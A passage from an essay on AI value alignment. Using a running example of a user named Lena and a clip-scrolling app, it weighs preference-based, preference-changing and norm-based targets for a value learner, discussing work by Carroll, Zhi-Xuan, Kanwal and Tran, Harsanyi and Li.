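| Get her to love scrolling | 113 | 36 |

If we score the plans by the preferences she would have at each point in time, the plan that changes her preferences scores highest, and by the end she would sincerely say that she had no regrets. If we score them by her present preferences, the app has no reason to change her preferences, but it would also steer her away from singing lessons that she would dislike for a month and be glad of for the rest of her life. We could add up the preferences of her past, present and future selves, but someone would have to decide how much weight each self gets.

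Micah Carroll and colleagues discussed this problem in 2024. According to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, solving it would require separating legitimate changes in what people value from illegitimate ones, and it is not obvious how. Some changes come from learning, and an AI system can treat those as the person discovering what she wanted. Others come from drift, deliberate effort, or adapting to circumstances that may be oppressive or addictive. In those cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so the corrected-preference approach can't choose between them.

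A learner that ignores this problem treats preferences as static. Smart and colleagues classed 53 percent of the papers they reviewed as treating values as static, but their readers agreed on this question only 51 percent of the time, so the figure is very rough.

*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, proposes to make the change itself the target. They describe preferences in four layers, which can conflict:

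- Short-term wants, such as Lena's urge to see the next clip.
- Practical goals, such as getting enough sleep.
- Identities and long-term commitments, such as thinking of herself as a reader.
- Abstract values, such as achievement or benevolence.

Kanwal and Tran treat these layers as quantities that change as a person interacts with an AI system, and alignment as the problem of governing those changes. The changes should leave her with coherent values that are grounded in fact and that she can endorse on reflection. The system should also stay within limits on manipulation, and when it is unsure what she wants, it should leave her more able to decide for herself.

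The strongest argument for this target is that influence is unavoidable. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that choosing something can make people like it more, mostly when their initial preferences were weak. Showing Lena any clips at all will affect her tastes, and an app that monitored those effects could notice that she reads less each month and cares less about reading. A learner aiming at one of the other targets might miss this, because each month her choices would match her preferences a little better.

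The conditions fail to settle which influences are acceptable. Reflection is the most important condition, but if the app has changed what Lena cares about, she may approve of the change when she reflects on it afterwards. We could require her approval both before and after. She might well agree today to learn to love singing, and she would probably refuse to learn to love scrolling. But this test would also block some good changes, because people who leave a cruel ideology would often have refused the change in advance. As Kanwal and Tran note, schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose, and many people approve. They approve because they think honesty is worth teaching and smoking is worth discouraging, and these are judgments about which preferences people should have.

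### Norms that people can justify to one another

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a value learner should not aim at preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences still matter as evidence of them. Preferences also vary with context, change over time and depend on other people's preferences, so a learner always has several sets to choose from. It needs some other standard for choosing among them, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that standard should be the target.

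For a system that serves one person, they propose aiming at the norms of its role. A tool for booking trips can safely maximize a reward learned from someone's choices, because people usually know how to trade cost against comfort when they travel. A general assistant should instead meet their ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it is unsure what the person wants. When two options are hard to compare, it helps her understand them and does not pretend to know which is better. It puts her values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, lets those values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm other people for her.

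They add that developers already do something like this. When an annotator judges which answer is more helpful or less harmful, she is usually judging how well each answer meets a standard, not which one she would like for herself. If so, some of the 82 percent of papers that Smart and colleagues classed as using preferences in place of values may be using them as evidence about norms. This doesn't make the evidence better, since the same annotators can judge harm differently when the question is worded differently.

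For systems that affect many people, the usual alternative is to add up their preferences. Harsanyi proved that if the people and the AI system all maximize expected utility, and the system prefers one option to another whenever all the people do, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. But the theorem does not supply the weights, and to choose them we have to compare how much different people gain.

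Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up their enjoyment favors allowing it. But the copyright holders could reasonably object, and on the contractualist view, which looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, their objection might count as a veto however many readers there are. Sugden has made a similar move in economics. *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, by Collins, explains that after rejecting hidden rational preferences, Sugden sets out to replace utilitarianism with contractarianism as the basis for economic advice.

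The obvious objection is that people may not agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have three replies:

- AI systems could follow norms that people would agree to if they bargained, which saves the cost of actual negotiations.
- Where a system affects hardly anyone but its user, people can each have their own, and no agreement is necessary.
- Agreement on norms is probably easier to reach than agreement on how to rank every outcome and weigh every person's preferences.

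The second reply is good. The third is plausible, but they give no evidence for it. The first brings back an old difficulty, because what people would agree to under fair conditions is a preference they don't actually have, so somebody has to work it out. A developer who does this alone might conclude that people would agree to whatever suits the developer.

Actual participation has its own drawbacks. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, supports involving affected groups, and cites a study of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States whose rules for AI differed from the developers'. But she warns that participation puts the burden of stating values on the groups themselves, so places with weak institutions for public discussion may get worse-aligned systems. Few developers seem to have involved affected groups at all. Smart and colleagues found that 91 percent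 of the papers they examined did not specify whose values they meant.

Norms do help in Lena's case. A rule that an app must not get around a time limit its user has set is easy to justify to almost everyone, including people who never want a limit. The company can follow it without knowing whether the real Lena is the one who sets the limit or the one who overrides it. So norms seem the best target for a learner's behavior while it is uncertain, particularly when its actions could change the person.

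They are not enough by themselves, because a good assistant still has to know what its user wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that it must learn each user's preferences, and treat this as a separate task from learning how to assist. For that task, the mentalist notion seems most useful, with corrections for plain mistakes of fact. If Lena asks for a quiet evening, the assistant has to know whether she would like a novel, a walk or forty minutes of clips with a firm end. Her past choices are some of the best evidence it has, as long as it doesn't assume that every hour she spent on clips after half past nine shows that she wants more of them.
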